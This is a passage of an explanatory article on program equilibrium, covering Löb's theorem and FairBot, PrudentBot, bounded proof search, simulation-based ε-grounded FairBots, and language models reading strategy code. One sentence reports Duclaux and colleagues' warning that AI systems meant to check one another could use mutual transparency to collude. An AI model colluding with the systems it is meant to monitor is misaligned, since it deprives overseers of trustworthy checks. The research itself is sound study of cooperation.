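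Copy-Now players defect here only because defection is on the "otherwise" branch. Suppose both players instead write "if he defects, defect, otherwise cooperate". The rules for player 1 become "D₁ if D₂" and "C₁ if not D₂", with matching rules for player 2, and only mutual cooperation passes the same test. If one player uses the original wording and the other uses the reversed wording, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

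Stable models could therefore serve as the selection rule that the Copy-Now pair lacked. With the reversed wording, this rule selects mutual cooperation, and the pair is a program equilibrium as long as an encounter without a stable model gives each player at most 3. However, the result again depends on how the players phrase their programs, which is the problem van der Hoek and colleagues wanted to remove. Their extra rule avoids this problem. Adding "C₁ or D₁" and "C₂ or D₂" to the original four rules makes mutual cooperation and mutual defection both stable, but we then need another way to choose between them.

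Proof-based programs such as FairBot can close a similar circle in favour of cooperation, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

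## How did later work get differently written programs to cooperate?

Barasz and colleagues objected in 2014 that van der Hoek and colleagues' approach "does not correspond to an algorithm", because many interesting cases have several coherent outcomes or none. The comparison with Nash equilibria is a fair defence of coherence as a description of programs, but it doesn't help anyone who has to run the programs.

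An algorithm can list both coherent outcomes of two Copy-Now programs, but each player's program must still choose a move, and nothing ensures that both choose moves from the same outcome.

### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz and colleagues' programs act on what they can prove. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about programs because we can encode program texts and proofs as numbers.

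Two FairBots seem to be stuck in a circle, each waiting to learn what the other does. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. His argument uses Löb's theorem, which applies to Peano arithmetic and stronger systems:

> If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, since such a system can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". The system can reason as follows:

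1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P". The fact that L is provable is then provable too, so P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, P is true.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

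1. By the definition of FairBot, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
4. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

FairBot settles whether two copies cooperate, which Copy-Now leaves open. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate. With two Copy-Now programs, A is true exactly if B is true, so both can be true or both false. With two FairBots, A is true exactly if B is *provable*, and B is true exactly if A is provable. Both could defect only if neither statement were provable, but Löb's theorem shows that both are, so both programs cooperate.

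The outcome depends on which action needs a proof. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same argument makes them both defect. The stable models of logic programming gave the opposite result for each rule because they don't allow circular support, which Löb's theorem does.

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. According to Barasz and colleagues, they cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different formal systems.

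Like this work, van der Hoek and colleagues' paper lets programs set conditions on behaviour, but its programs don't search for proofs. Their guards only have to be true of the finished record. This difference matters for the guard "if I cooperate, he cooperates". Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates if it can *prove* this statement. Against an unconditional defector, the guard has no coherent outcome, but the proof-based program defects. Its defection makes the statement true, but the statement has no proof, so the program doesn't cooperate.

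There is also little sign that the paper directly influenced this later work. Barasz and colleagues mention it only to explain why they chose another method, and neither Oesterheld's note nor Cooper and colleagues' work on simulation cites it.

### Asking how the opponent treats a defector

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. Copy-Now does the same. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

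- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector, which may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

An unconditional cooperator can be exploited, while FairBot is unexploitable only if we assume its proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the defector cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with the defector. PrudentBot is unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

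An algorithm can work out what programs of this kind do when they meet, and two members of the team wrote one to check their results. A standard method evaluates statements about the programs' moves level by level. A statement counts as provable at one level if it is true at every lower level, so every statement counts as provable at level 0. The truth values eventually stop changing from one level to the next, and these final values give the programs' actual moves. The table shows the first program's move in three encounters.

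| Level | FairBot and FairBot | FairBot and an unconditional defector | PrudentBot and an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C |
| 2 and above | C | D | D |

PrudentBot takes one level longer to settle because its second test assumes consistency, which is false at level 0. The method can't be applied to two Copy-Now programs because their conditions don't mention provability.

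Van der Hoek and colleagues' guards can't express PrudentBot's second test, because they describe only what the players do in the actual encounter. Programs like FairBot need some test involving a third party if they are to defect against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program checks only how its opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. When the program's cooperation with FairBot is provable, FairBot's cooperation is as certain as the unconditional cooperator's, so the program can't distinguish the two.

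Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to suggest that taking advantage of a program that always cooperates need not be wrong. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it doesn't, so in a sense it cooperates with you. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above cannot be run, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Oesterheld explained to Filan that Andrew Critch solved this problem in 2019 with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length. Two FairBots that limit the length of the proofs they search for still cooperate if their limits are high enough, and the limits need not be equal.

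Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The work also settles, for a specific proof system, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. It concerns two programs with the same search limit:

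- DupocBot, a FairBot with a search limit, defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates.
- CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

The proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other. The rules of the proof system are the same for both words, so the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions when they play each other. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

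Search limits also create a new difficulty for tests like PrudentBot's second one. Proving that FairBot defects against another program requires proving that its search fails, and this proof may be longer than the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues trace several unresolved encounters to an open question about how long such proofs must be.

They also studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. Each program receives a probability for every program it might be facing, and it cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is high enough. The experiments used eight programs and varied transparency from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent's identity, to 1, where the identity is certain. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative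 equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reached it.

This sharp threshold depends on what Duclaux and colleagues assumed about the unresolved encounters. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. They also warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

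### Running the opponent's program

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program, the ε-grounded FairBot, that needs nothing more:

> With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two of these programs meet, one simulation may start another inside it, forming a chain. Each run has a probability ε of stopping the chain, so with ε = 0.05 the chain has 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

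With the payoffs used so far, an unconditional defector gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.95, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting only some of the time is also worse than always cooperating. A program that cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 1.2 + 2.75q − 0.95q², which increases with q and reaches 3 at q = 1. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium, although each is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with a defector one time in twenty.

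The method fails with three players. If each program runs both of the others, the simulations multiply, and with ε = 0.05 the process has about a 5% chance of finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random depth, then run the others with random numbers that place them at smaller depths, so the process must end.

What these programs can achieve depends on whether they share a source of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than his threat point. This is essentially the same range of payoffs as in Tennenholtz's theorem, but the programs don't have to compare texts. For programs without a shared source, Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

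Cooper and colleagues show that the lack of shared random numbers limits what programs can achieve by simulating one another. In their example, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Punishing a defector therefore takes both of the other pirates. If a pirate's program defects only some of the time, the other two programs simulate it separately, so often only one of them detects a defection and hires the lawyer. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use one another's texts only by running them can't sustain full cooperation in this game, if we exclude programs that strategically fail to halt, although Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

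Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with programs that run simulations. Suppose FairBot meets an ε-grounded FairBot. If FairBot can prove that its opponent cooperates, it cooperates, and the opponent then cooperates whether or not it copies FairBot's action. By Löb's theorem, the opponent's cooperation is provable, so both cooperate. Oesterheld shows that the programs also cooperate in every pairing among FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, the program that tries to prove "if I cooperate, he cooperates", and a modified PrudentBot, and that every such pair is an equilibrium. An ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with a defector, so PrudentBot's second test must be modified to accept opponents that defect against a defector with probability 1 − ε. None of these programs cooperates with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

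### Language models as readers of code

A language model can also read a program and judge what it is likely to do, without a proof or a simulation. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call such models "approximate interpreters" and credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the first work of this kind.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict from code whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names so that the models couldn't rely on them, and in a harder version they scrambled every name in the code. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the first version and 84.2% on the second.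 These were 2025 models, so current ones would probably do better. But the opponent is fixed, so the test leaves out the hardest part of a program game, which is predicting a program whose behaviour depends on the model's own answer.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds of rewriting. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is a sensible way to play a repeated game, but this result shows little about cooperation between programs that meet only once.

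In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players describe their strategies in ordinary language instead of code, and a language model decides whether each one shares money with another player or keeps it all. One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Glass points out that two Mirrors can consistently both share or both keep everything, the same tie as with two Copy-Now programs. The two descriptions don't settle which happens, so Claude Opus 4.6 used its own judgement and decided that they share.

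All of this work aims for cooperation that survives harmless differences between programs, but there is no generally accepted definition of such robustness. Oesterheld told Filan in 2026 that it remains an intuitive notion, and that a game theorist who saw his work at a conference found this strange. One could require a program to treat opponents alike if they behave alike, as Barasz and colleagues do. But Filan noticed that two text-comparing programs that differ only in the order of their branches look like trivial variants, yet behave differently because each cooperates only with its own copies. It is also unclear how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

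Wooldridge has since worked on rational verification, which adds agents' preferences to model checking. Coherent outcomes leave these preferences out. Each agent has a goal, written as a formula of temporal logic. Rational verification involves checking whether a property is true in some or all of the system's Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent that fails to achieve its goal could achieve it by changing only its own strategy.
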